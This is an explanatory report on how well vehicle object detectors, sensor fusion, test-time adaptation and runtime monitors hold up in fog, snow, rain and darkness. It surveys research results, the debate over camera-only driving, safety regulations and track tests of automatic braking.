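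A gated camera fires an infrared laser flash and opens its shutter after a set delay. If the shutter opens 200 nanoseconds after the flash and closes at 400, the camera records laser light from objects between 30 and 60 metres away and excludes most of the light scattered back by nearer fog, rain or snow. It works in the dark and produces a detailed image without colour. Fog still weakens the laser light on its way to the object and back, so gating recovers only part of the visibility lost.

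Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that people, animals and engines give off, so they work in the dark. Bijelic and colleagues' car carries one that can register temperature differences of less than 0.1 °C, at a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. A person stands out on a cold night but may be hard to distinguish from a wall or road that the sun has warmed to a similar temperature. Rain and wet snow cool surfaces and make their temperatures more alike, and dense fog absorbs and scatters thermal radiation. Bijelic and colleagues' main comparison of detectors leaves out the thermal camera, so it doesn't show how many more pedestrians a detector would find at night with one.

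### Fusion detectors trained in clear weather

A fusion detector combines several sensors. Bijelic and colleagues recorded about 10,000 kilometres of driving in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in 2019. They trained detectors only on clear-weather recordings, including night driving, and tested them on other routes in clear weather, light fog, dense fog (visibility under 100 metres), and snow or rain. The scores are average precision for cars rated moderately difficult to detect.

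| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, joined at the input | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All four, joined before the final boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
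| All four, with features exchanged at several depths | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, with entropy weighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The colour camera's score rose slightly in dense fog, which suggests that the foggy test scenes were easier. Bijelic and colleagues mention that there may be fewer cars on the road in bad weather, and that the cars hide each other less. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem.

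In clear weather, the two simple fusion detectors did slightly better than the camera alone. In dense fog, they scored 9 to 10 points below it. They had learned to rely on lidar in clear weather and continued to do so when fog made it unreliable. Lost information can't explain their lower scores, because they received the same camera images plus data from three other sensors.

A small example shows how training can produce this. Suppose a detector adds up camera evidence *c* and lidar evidence *l*:

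$$\text{score} = w_c\,c + w_l\,l$$

In clear weather, a car gives a camera signal of *c* = 1 and a stronger lidar signal of *l* = 2, while an empty road gives 0 for both. If the target score for cars is 1, gradient descent starting from zero ends with weights of 0.2 for the camera and 0.4 for lidar. In fog, the lidar signal from the car disappears and the score falls to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the car even though it is still visible to the camera. This is the same kind of mistake as style overfitting, since training in clear weather never penalises the dependence on lidar.

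One remedy is to switch off sensors at random during training, as Bijelic and colleagues did for their detector. In the example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, either sensor could detect the car alone. But training with missing sensors doesn't necessarily prepare a detector for false signals. If snow near the car produces a lidar signal of 2 where the road is empty, the same weights give a score of 0.6 and a false detection.

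Bijelic and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the readings are in each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, using entropy:

$$\rho = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of pixels in the patch with value *i*. A patch of uniform grey has zero entropy, while one with many different values has high entropy. The network turns this number into weights between 0 and 1 for the sensors' features. The measure is limited because a patch full of sensor noise also has high entropy.

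Entropy weighting added 4.2 points in dense fog and 5.3 in clear weather, so the scores in the table don't support Bijelic and colleagues' claim that it helps especially under severe distortion. Exchanging features at several depths improved robustness more, adding 8.8 points in dense fog and 2.3 in clear weather compared with joining the sensors just before the final boxes.

Two domain adaptation methods, applied to the camera images using pictures from bad weather, scored 78.1 and 77.0 in dense fog, no better than the 78.3 of the unadapted camera detector. Both methods are old and may be weak, but these results provide no evidence that style was limiting the camera detector in this fog. Adding other sensors did improve detection, provided that the network combined them well.

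### When snow covers the camera

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested how detectors that use several sensors perform when the camera fails. They used K-Radar, a set of 58 drives recorded with camera, lidar and 4D radar in weather from clear skies to heavy snow. They sorted the drives by whether the camera image was unobstructed, partly covered, or so fully covered that no object was visible. The table gives average precision for cars, with boxes viewed from above, for two lidar–radar detectors and three ways of adding the camera.

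| Detector | Clear view | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added, all parts trained together | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added to frozen lidar–radar backbone | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with reliability weighting | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
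| 3D-LRF, camera added, all parts trained together | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added to frozen lidar–radar backbone | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added with reliability weighting | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Covering the camera lowered L4DR's score by 3.4 points and 3D-LRF's by up to 13.4, although both could still use their lidar and radar data. K-Radar's training drives include bad weather and covered cameras, so a lack of such examples doesn't explain the result. More varied training data alone may therefore not teach a fusion detector when to ignore a sensor.

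The reliability weighting works as follows:

1. People label each image as clean, partly covered or fully covered.
2. The network compares camera features with lidar–radar features from the same place. It learns to give matching pairs a high similarity in clean images and a low one in fully covered images.
3. These similarities become training labels for a small network that estimates the reliability *R* of every part of the image, from 0 to 1.
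4. The detector multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8*R*, so a completely unreliable region keeps a fifth of its strength.

Only the last two parts of this system, the reliability estimate and the multiplication, run in the car. When Park and colleagues let the network learn *R* from detection errors alone, without the human labels, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. With the labels, and an allowance for small errors in how the sensors line up, the score rose to 82.0. The method estimates only the camera's reliability, so it doesn't help if the lidar or radar is faulty.

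Other designs let the detector work without one of its sensors. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses three decoders, which turn features into boxes. One uses camera features, one uses lidar features and one uses both. A router picks a decoder for each candidate object. If mud covers the left of the camera lens, the lidar decoder can handle objects on that side while the decoder that uses both sensors handles the rest. *SARFusion* (2026) adds an estimate of how reliable each sensor is over the whole scene, because fog affects everything in view while a parked van may hide a single pedestrian.

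Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, convert the features of all three sensors to a common format and compare them patch by patch. Their detector scored 87.2 on K-Radar for boxes viewed from above, compared with 82.0 for Park and colleagues, but the two teams may have used different settings. An overall score also doesn't show how well the detector works when a sensor fails.

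Several of these tests use failures that the researchers chose in advance. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that ordinary camera–lidar fusion performs much worse when either input is missing or corrupted, and tests its remedy on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark of sensor corruptions. *SARFusion* criticises many earlier methods for focusing on predefined corruptions. For example, a detector that handles a missing camera may still fail when slush slides down the lens and covers half of it.

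*SAMFusion* (2025) points out that developers typically validate fusion methods in good weather, and adds a gated camera to the usual three sensors. Park and colleagues' version of it scored 56.7 on K-Radar, well below the 77.5 that L4DR scored with only lidar and radar. But they had no gated images and discarded the radar's height data, so the result is weak evidence of how the complete system would perform.

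### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and its driver-assistance system now relies on cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Tesla argues that vision can suffice, since people drive with their eyes, and that extra sensors can contradict the cameras and leave the software without a clear way to choose between them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with lidar and radar. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras could roughly match a human driver, but says safety then stops improving "way too early" for a driverless car.

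The fog tests give Tesla's first argument some support. The colour camera was by far the best single sensor in dense fog, scoring 78.3 against 25.2 for lidar. But the test scored boxes around cars in the image, a task that suits cameras, and ignored pedestrians and errors in distance. Human driving shows that eyes and a brain are enough for human-level safety, but not that a particular camera and detector are. Human-level safety would also fall short of Dolgov's aim, which is to do better than people.

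Experiments give good support to the argument about disagreement as a criticism of simple fusion. Bijelic and colleagues and Park and colleagues both found that adding sensors could make detection worse, but that better fusion mostly removed the harm. In dense fog, the best four-sensor detector beat the camera alone by 3.2 points. Disagreement is a reason to train and test fusion carefully, but only a weak reason to remove the sensors. A manufacturer that can't afford this work or the extra computing power might still reasonably prefer a single type of sensor.

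Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the harm from glare. All image sensors turn photons into charge, so the phrase probably means that the network uses raw readings without the usual ISP. That could help where an ISP merges bright values, and one test offers limited support. Wang, Liang and colleagues list scores for PascalRAW, a set of daylight photographs. Under overexposure, a detector with a conventional ISP fell from 88.1 to 85.6, while one trained on raw data stayed at 87.7. But the overexposure was simulated in software, so the test didn't include light scattered inside the lens. Raw readings also can't restore a pixel that has reached its limit or remove the photon noise of scattered headlamp light. None of these experiments tested Tesla's system, and in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

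Dolgov illustrates how sensors fail differently with a Waymo car that had a branch stuck in its wipers. The branch blocked a camera, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. The closest experiment is Park and colleagues' test with fully covered camera images, where L4DR still scored 59.0 using lidar and radar. A camera-only car with a blocked camera would have to stop or rely on its remaining cameras. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and average precision doesn't measure that risk.

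Having several sensors helps less when the same weather degrades all of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, only 1% of pedestrians go undetected by both sensors, but if fog causes half of each sensor's misses and hides the same people from both, at least 5% do. Radar is less likely to fail in fog when the camera and lidar do, but snow can weaken all three. Using camera, lidar and radar data weighted by reliability, L4DR scored 82.0 in normal weather and 60.4 in heavy snow, although differences between the scenes may explain part of the drop.

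## Adapting, warning and stopping while the car is driving

Training data and sensors cannot prepare a car for every condition it will meet. A car that leaves its source domain can update its detector as it drives, warn that the detector has become unreliable, or stop driving.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

The simplest test-time adaptation changes only the means and standard deviations stored in the batch-normalisation layers. In the earlier dusk example, the stored daytime statistics, a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, erased the pattern of edges. If software replaces them with those of the dusk image, 2.5 and 1.12, the layer's output is the same as by day. This needs no labels. To avoid abrupt jumps, the software can blend old and new values:

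$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + m\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

With *m* = 0.1, the stored mean moves from 5 to 4.75 after one dusk image and to about 3.4 after ten.

As in one-shot style adaptation, the new statistics also reflect content, so a white lorry ahead can dominate them for as long as the car follows it. A large batch of varied images would average this out, but a car can't wait to collect one before deciding whether to brake. Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) point out in *CD-Buffer* that these methods become unstable with small batches, though their own experiments use batches of 16.

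Even then, adapting only the normalisation layers can make a detector worse. In dense simulated fog on Cityscapes, Song and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scored 11.9 mAP50 without adaptation and 8.7 with only those layers adapted. The two figures come from separate experiments, but their full method's scores in those experiments differ by only 0.7, so the drop is probably real.

The full method compares each channel's features with averages stored from the source domain. It suppresses channels that have shifted a lot and adds small filters that learn to compensate. The table compares its mAP50 scores with those of two older methods. Buffer TTA also adds small filters, while ActMAD updates the whole network to bring its channel statistics back to their source values.

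| Test condition | Unadapted | Buffer TTA | ActMAD | CD-Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, computed fog, 50 m visibility | 21.3 | 23.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| ACDC, real fog | 16.5 | 24.2 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| ACDC, real snow | 11.0 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| ACDC, real rain | 7.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| ACDC, real night | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 8.9 |

CD-Buffer gained 23.5 points in synthetic fog but only 4.1 on real night images. Although the night score nearly doubled, the detector was still useless for driving. Synthetic fog suits methods that correct channel statistics, as it suited Normalization Perturbation, whereas the ACDC images also show new streets.

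*Continual Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on the Diverse Weather Dataset. Its detector adapted as it went through the four unseen conditions in sequence. The average rose from 27.9 to 30.7, with gains of 6.1 points at rainy dusk and 5.0 on rainy nights. Danish and colleagues say the rain in both conditions is simulated. The detector gained 0.3 points in fog and lost 0.2 on clear nights. SKIP, an older method that automatically skips some updates, lost 2.9 points on clear nights. Clear nights came last, so some of that loss may come from earlier adaptation to rain and fog.

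### Training on the detector's own boxes

Self-training uses the teacher–student scheme described for domain adaptation, but runs it in the car. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RF-DETR, one image at a time. The teacher also provides the detections used to drive the car, and its boxes become provisional labels if their confidence is at least 0.3.

On Foggy Cityscapes, the unadapted RF-DETR scored 56.1 mAP50. Adapting it with FogTTA raised the score to 57.6, and training it on labelled foggy images raised it to 60.8, so FogTTA achieved about a third of the gain that labels gave. Most of FogTTA's gain came from its confidence threshold and a loss that gives doubtful boxes less weight. Without these safeguards, the score was 56.3. Abedi and colleagues tested the detector after it had adapted to the whole foggy training set, so 57.6 doesn't show how well it would perform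 when a car first enters fog.

The threshold is hard to set because a high one discards real pedestrians from the labels and a low one admits false boxes. The updated teacher produces the next set of labels, so either error can grow.

Some methods avoid provisional labels and instead train the detector to be more certain. They reduce the entropy of each prediction,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

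where *p* is the probability that a box contains, say, a person. The entropy is 0.67 at *p* = 0.4 and 0.33 at *p* = 0.1. If a woman in fog scores 0.4, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to lower her score. The update makes the detector more certain that nobody is there.

Song and colleagues tested how such errors build up by running detectors through three densities of simulated fog ten times. In the lightest fog, ActMAD's score fell from 64.7 in the first round to 46.7 in the tenth, below the 50.5 of a detector that never adapted. CD-Buffer's score fell from 69.9 to 63.5, with the decline starting by the fifth round, but stayed well above that of the unadapted detector.

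### Tunnels and other sudden changes

A car entering a tunnel goes from daylight to dim lamps in about a second. At 80 km/h, it spends 22 seconds in a tunnel 500 metres long. If it makes ten updates a second at FogTTA's rate of a thousandth per update, the teacher's weights move only a fifth of the way towards the student's by the exit. The detector hardly benefits inside the tunnel, and it is still partly adapted to the dim light when it returns to daylight. Faster updates would help in the tunnel but make single bad frames more dangerous.

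The COCO-C results in *Continual Adaptation* show how adapting to one condition can spoil the next. A teacher–student detector first met three kinds of noise and did slightly better than the unadapted detector, averaging 11.4 against 10.0. Then came defocus blur, where it scored 4.0 against 12.6. Over all 15 corruptions, the unadapted detector averages 15.5, the teacher–student detector 14.5 and ActMAD 10.5, while SKIP and the paper's own method reach 20.9 and 21.6. (These averages leave out the clean images, which the published averages include for some methods and not for others.)

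Adaptation can also make a detector less accurate on its source domain. After adapting to the 15 corruptions, the detector using ActMAD scored 34.3 on clean images, down from 44.2 before adaptation. With the method in *Continual Adaptation*, it scored 42.4, partly because the method pulls object features back towards class averages from the source domain. *TTA-DAME* (2025) combines several detectors and augments the training images to resemble the expected conditions. A car that has suitable weights for darkness can switch to them at the tunnel entrance, but it still has to detect that it is dark.

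### Why a changing detector is hard to approve

If a detector adapts its weights while the car is driving, the weights that passed testing in March may no longer be in use by June. Two cars of the same model may also have different weights by then, because one spent the spring in coastal fog and the other in a dry city. After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights in use at that moment to reproduce the detector's decision.

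A manufacturer could limit the problem by updating only a few parameters, capping how much they can change, and returning to the approved weights after each drive. It would then have to show that every permitted setting is safe, which is easier for one gain factor than for millions of weights. The alternative is to collect difficult images from the fleet, retrain the detector at the factory and test the new version before release. This is slower, but it gives the approving authority a fixed detector to examine. It seems the better choice at present, because adapting while driving has brought modest gains on real nights.

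### Confidence under domain shift

Checking a detector's confidence is a reliable way to notice failure only if the detector is well calibrated. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found that detectors were poorly calibrated inside and outside their training domain. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on the synthetic street images of Sim10k was much worse calibrated on Cityscapes than one trained on Cityscapes itself.

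The earlier toy detector, which had come to depend on brightness, shows why confidence can stay high. Its score was 2*e* − 1.5*s* − 1.5, where *e* is edge strength and *s* is brightness. A standard formula turns a score into a confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

In this formula, *e* is the constant 2.718. By day, with *s* = 1, the detector's confidence that an object is a person is 0.73 for the pedestrian and 0.27 for the lamp post. At night, with *s* = 0.2 and the same edges, these values rise to 0.90 and 0.55. The detector now reports the lamp post as a person, and its average confidence has gone up. The formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images.

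Deshmukh and colleagues note that confidence scores can also be wrong in the other direction, and that the error varies with class and object size. The usual correction rescales the scores using labelled images from the same conditions, which a car entering unfamiliar weather doesn't have. Errors in confidence also undermine self-training, which uses confidence to choose its labels.

Missed objects are a more basic problem. If the detector produces no box for the woman at the junction, there is no low score to trigger a warning.

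### Monitors for images and features

A monitor is separate software that checks the detector's input, internal features or output while the car drives. Automotive engineers call the broader function degradation detection, and NHTSA is examining it in its investigation of Tesla crashes.

Image-quality monitors can measure the brightness, contrast or sharpness of an image, or the share of its pixels at maximum white. A patch that never changes while the car moves is probably dirt on the lens. These checks need little computation and show what triggered a warning. But image quality alone doesn't determine whether a detector works. GIFT kept much more of its score in the fog of Cityscapes-C than the standard Faster R-CNN did, so the two would need different warning thresholds.

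Feature monitors compare the network's internal statistics with those from training. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy for this comparison, to signal that a detector may need retraining. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) checks whether the pattern of active neurons resembles one from training. On a traffic-sign classifier without domain shift, this monitor flagged 4.6% of images, and the classifier was wrong on 55% of those.

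A change in conditions is fairly easy to detect. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), a monitor for an emergency braking system made no errors on 50 drives with a change in the images. When the change was in the braking distances instead, it missed 11 to 14 of 50 drives. A variant that gave more weight to the image regions that mattered for braking missed only 2 or 3, but raised 3 or 4 false alarms in the test with changed images.

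Predicting missed objects is much harder. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages each feature channel over the image at four depths of the backbone, and trains a small network to predict from these averages whether the detector has missed anything. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for a lidar detector, using five statistics per channel over four successive frames. The table gives the probability that a random frame with a missed object receives a higher warning score than a random frame without one, where 0.5 is chance.

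| Detector and data | Confidence only | Feature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CenterPoint (lidar), nuScenes | 0.44 | 0.70 |

On BDD100K, the more varied of the two camera datasets, adding internal features to the confidence scores gave almost no improvement over the scores alone. The lidar result looks different because Yatbaz and colleagues used only the highest confidence score in each frame, whereas Keser and Knoll trained a classifier on the scores. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and therefore to have a higher top score, so using that score without training did worse than chance.

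None of these tests moved the monitor to a new domain. Keser and Knoll trained and tested on the same dataset each time, and Yatbaz and colleagues used only nuScenes. A monitor trained on daytime features can overfit to their style, as a detector can, so its accuracy on its first snowy night could be much lower than in the table.

### When the monitor fails with the camera

If headlamp glare removes every trace of the woman from the image, a monitor that uses the same pixels can report the glare but not that a person is missing. If her dark coat blends into a dark wall in an otherwise good image, the features may look like those of an empty pavement, and then no monitor of that camera will raise an alarm.

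Disagreement monitors flag likely errors by comparing detections that should match. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares detections between the two cameras of a stereo pair and between successive frames. If the detector finds a person in one frame, loses her in the next and then finds her again, it probably missed her in between. This catches occasional misses, but a style-overfitted detector may miss her in every frame from both cameras, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

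Radar or lidar provides a more independent check on the camera, unless the weather also hides the pedestrian from those sensors. Yatbaz and colleagues object that sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their cost. This objection is weaker for a car that already uses several sensors to detect objects. Even in such a car, a radar echo with no matching camera detection may come from a pedestrian the camera missed or from a drain cover, so the monitor will either overlook some missed pedestrians or raise many false alarms.

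### False alarms and warning time

The lidar monitor shows how bad this trade-off can be. In Yatbaz and colleagues' test, the detector missed a road user in the corridor ahead in about 15% of frames. To catch 80% of these frames, the monitor also had to warn on half of the others. In 1,000 frames, or just over eight minutes, that gives about 122 correct warnings and 425 false ones. To catch 95%, it would warn on nearly 790 of the 1,000. A driver would soon ignore it, and a driverless car that stopped at every warning would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues describe it as a low-cost supplementary signal, not a complete safety mechanism.

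Grouping warnings over several seconds would remove some false alarms, but it would also delay the warning. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020) proposes that a car hand control to its driver when it predicts poor detection. A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, understand the road and take the wheel. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, allows at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before the car begins an emergency stop. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in 10 seconds.

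The longest warning that Yatbaz and colleagues tested was 2.5 seconds, or 69 metres at about 100 km/h. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.69 for the current frame to 0.67. This may be partly because some misses had already begun at the time of the warning and then continued. Handing over to a driver can work when conditions change gradually, as at dusk, but not when the car is already failing to detect a pedestrian.

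### The operational design domain

A car can avoid some of these failures by not driving in conditions that its maker hasn't tested. Its operational design domain defines the conditions in which it may drive. A driverless taxi might be limited to mapped city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or on lit streets at night. It might be allowed to drive in light rain but not in snow or in fog with visibility below 150 metres.

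Limits on speed and visibility belong together. Take a one-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. At speed *v*, in metres per second, the stopping distance is

$$d = v + \frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 100 km/h the stopping distance is 105 metres. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians only up to 50 metres away in fog, the car has to stay below about 64 km/h to stop in time. It may be able to keep driving at that lower speed, provided that someone has measured the 50-metre range for this detector in this kind of fog.

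The car also has to detect when it reaches a limit. Clocks and maps are enough to identify some limits, and a rain sensor or a weather service helps with others, but forecasts may miss a fog bank in a valley. For such fog, the car depends on its monitors, which make errors.

An operational design domain also differs from a source domain because it describes the outside world rather than the images in the training set. "Lit streets at night" may include orange sodium lamps when all the training images show white ones. An update to the image signal processor changes the style of the images without taking the car outside its approved conditions, so a weather limit will never detect the change.

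When the car reaches a limit, it begins a fallback manoeuvre. It may slow down, pull onto the hard shoulder, stop in its lane or ask a driver to take over. Each option needs some working perception. A car that stops because its perception is poor must still find a gap in the traffic and avoid the cyclist beside it. A stationary car in fog is also a hazard to the cars behind. It is safer to begin the manoeuvre while the sensors still work moderately well, but this means accepting more false alarms.

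### What the rules ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as a detector missing people in fog because of how it was trained. Manufacturers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and look for scenarios they haven't yet thought of. They define and justify the acceptable level of risk themselves, so the standard sets no minimum detection rate.

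ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, which is less than a full ISO standard. According to Keser and Knoll, it explicitly calls for run-time monitoring. Like ISO 21448, it governs how a manufacturer develops a system and argues for its safety, but provides no common set of test images.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two have the same content but belong to separate treaties, and only the UN Regulation lets a car approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems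 and are expected to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts their entry into force roughly a month after adoption. Different procedures under the two treaties may explain the conflict.

Under the draft, the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor the cars after release. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

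This flexibility is justified because a fixed set of foggy images would soon become a training target, and no fixed list can cover every camera and city. But it also means that one manufacturer may test its detector in real freezing fog and another only in simulation, and an assessor has to judge whether both arguments are good enough. Draft guidance on how to define an operational design domain was still under revision in September 2026. China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

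The US rule on emergency braking, FMVSS 127, does contain performance tests. It would require new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark, by September 2029. NHTSA estimates it will save at least 360 lives a year. An amendment in November 2024 corrected the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. Carmakers have challenged the rule in court, and the Trump administration imposed a freeze. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in April 2026, in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that carmakers didn't know whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect.

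The night test is the closest these rules come to testing for domain shift, because a detector that works only in daylight would fail it. But it measures whether the whole car brakes in a few prescribed scenes, which a manufacturer can train for. None of the four rules requires a manufacturer to state its detector's source domain and measure how many more people the detector misses outside it.

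## Track tests, crashes and investigations of cars on the road

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it begins to brake half a second after detecting a pedestrian, it covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. If the detector finds her only at 40 metres, the car has 30 metres left for braking and hits her at

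$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 30} \approx 12.6 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 45 km/h.

The car covers the lost 20 metres in one second, so a detector that processes ten images a second only has to miss her in ten successive images to turn a safe stop into this collision. Ten misses would hardly change the detector's score on a benchmark with thousands of images.

Track tests measure whether a real car stops in time, which depends on the combined performance of its sensors, its detector, its brakes and the software that decides when to brake.

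### Braking in artificial rain

In *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American motoring club AAA drove four popular 2020 crossovers, from Buick, Hyundai, Toyota and Volkswagen, towards a stationary dummy car on a closed track. In simulated rain, 17% of the runs at 40 km/h and 33% of those at 56 km/h ended in a collision. In separate lane-keeping tests, the cars crossed the lane marking in 69% of the rainy runs. AAA also stamped the windscreens with a mixture of insects, dirt and water, and none of those runs ended in a collision.

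The rain came from a nozzle above the windscreen and mainly disturbed the view through the glass. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the water never reached the road or the tyres, so longer braking distances on wet asphalt can't explain the collisions. Real rain would also fill the air between the two cars and make the road slippery, so these percentages may well be too low for a real storm.

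A shorter detection range would explain why more cars crashed at the higher speed. With a half-second delay and a dry-road deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 23 metres from 56 km/h. A car that recognises the dummy at 18 metres would therefore stop in time at 40 km/h but not at 56 km/h. But the same pattern would appear if the detector detected the dummy early and the braking software waited too long for confirmation, and AAA's collision figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

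The tests also don't separate the effects of style and lost information, because water on the glass affects both. Dirt also hides parts of the scene but caused no collisions, so covering a small part of the view was evidently not enough to make these cars fail. The stamped dirt pattern may have hidden much less than the running water did.

### Pedestrians after dark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, began testing automatic braking for pedestrians at night in 2022. In one test an adult dummy crosses the road, and in the other it moves along the edge of the lane. The light around the track stays below 1 lux, roughly that of a full moon. Cars approach at 19 and 40 km/h in the crossing test and at 40 and 60 km/h in the lane-edge test. Each setting has five runs, with separate trials on low and high beam.

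IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) rates 23 cars, SUVs and small pickups. In daylight, 19 earned one of the top two ratings, but only 11 did at night. Four received no credit in the dark because in several tests they barely slowed or didn't slow at all before hitting the dummy. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed, with both low and high beams.

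The headlights made a large difference. Most cars with the second-highest rating avoided the dummy on high beam in all but the fastest test, but did poorly on low beam. This could be because high beams put more light on the dummy, so less information is lost, or because they make the image look more like a daytime one, which would help a detector that had overfitted to daylight. Comparing the Pathfinder with the four cars without credit doesn't show which explanation is right, because the cars have different headlights, cameras and software.

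Three of the 23 vehicles, all Volkswagens, detected pedestrians with radar alone. IIHS calculated their night ratings from their daytime results. All three got the second-lowest rating, so a sensor that works equally well by day and night isn't necessarily good at detecting pedestrians.

IIHS also compared the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian braking. The technology cut pedestrian crashes by more than a quarter overall but showed no benefit on unlit roads at night. This is stronger evidence than the track ratings because it comes from real streets and pedestrians. The lack of benefit on unlit roads is worrying because three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen at night. However, the study covered older systems, and the comparison for unlit roads included fewer crashes, so it could have missed a small benefit.

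Later results suggest improvement. In 2024, IIHS replaced its separate day and night pedestrian tests with a combined test (IIHS, 2025). By 24 March 2026, it had given 45 vehicles its highaward, which requires a good pedestrian rating (IIHS, 2026). The Ford Explorer and Volkswagen Atlas, which had the second-lowest night rating in 2022, now hold the lower award, which requires at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. The combined rating makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came at night, and both awards also require decent headlights.

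Tesla's Cybertruck, which relies only on cameras, is one of the 45, so a camera-only vehicle can do well in such a test. But the 2022 night tests took place on dry pavement with no oncoming headlamps, and a good result under those conditions is little evidence of how a vehicle would perform in glare or fog.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, also made its crash-avoidance tests more varied in 2026 by adding "robustness layers". These repeat the standard tests with changes such as darkness, roadside clutter or a target that approaches at a different angle. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how some of these changes affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with a long-range radar and a production-grade camera that has its own detection software. They drove it towards target cars and counted how often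 each sensor reported an object close to the target's true position.

At night, the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in its distance and speed, while the radar was hardly affected. This test measures the detector more directly than the IIHS ratings do, because it doesn't involve the braking software. But the camera outputs detections, not images, so Perez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its sensor or its neural network caused the worse results. They tested only one camera and one radar, and didn't test detection of pedestrians.

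They conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the braking logic, without more accurate sensors. This seems more optimistic than the camera results justify. It may be true of a car that also has radar, but if a car relies on cameras alone, its braking logic can't respond to an object they failed to detect.

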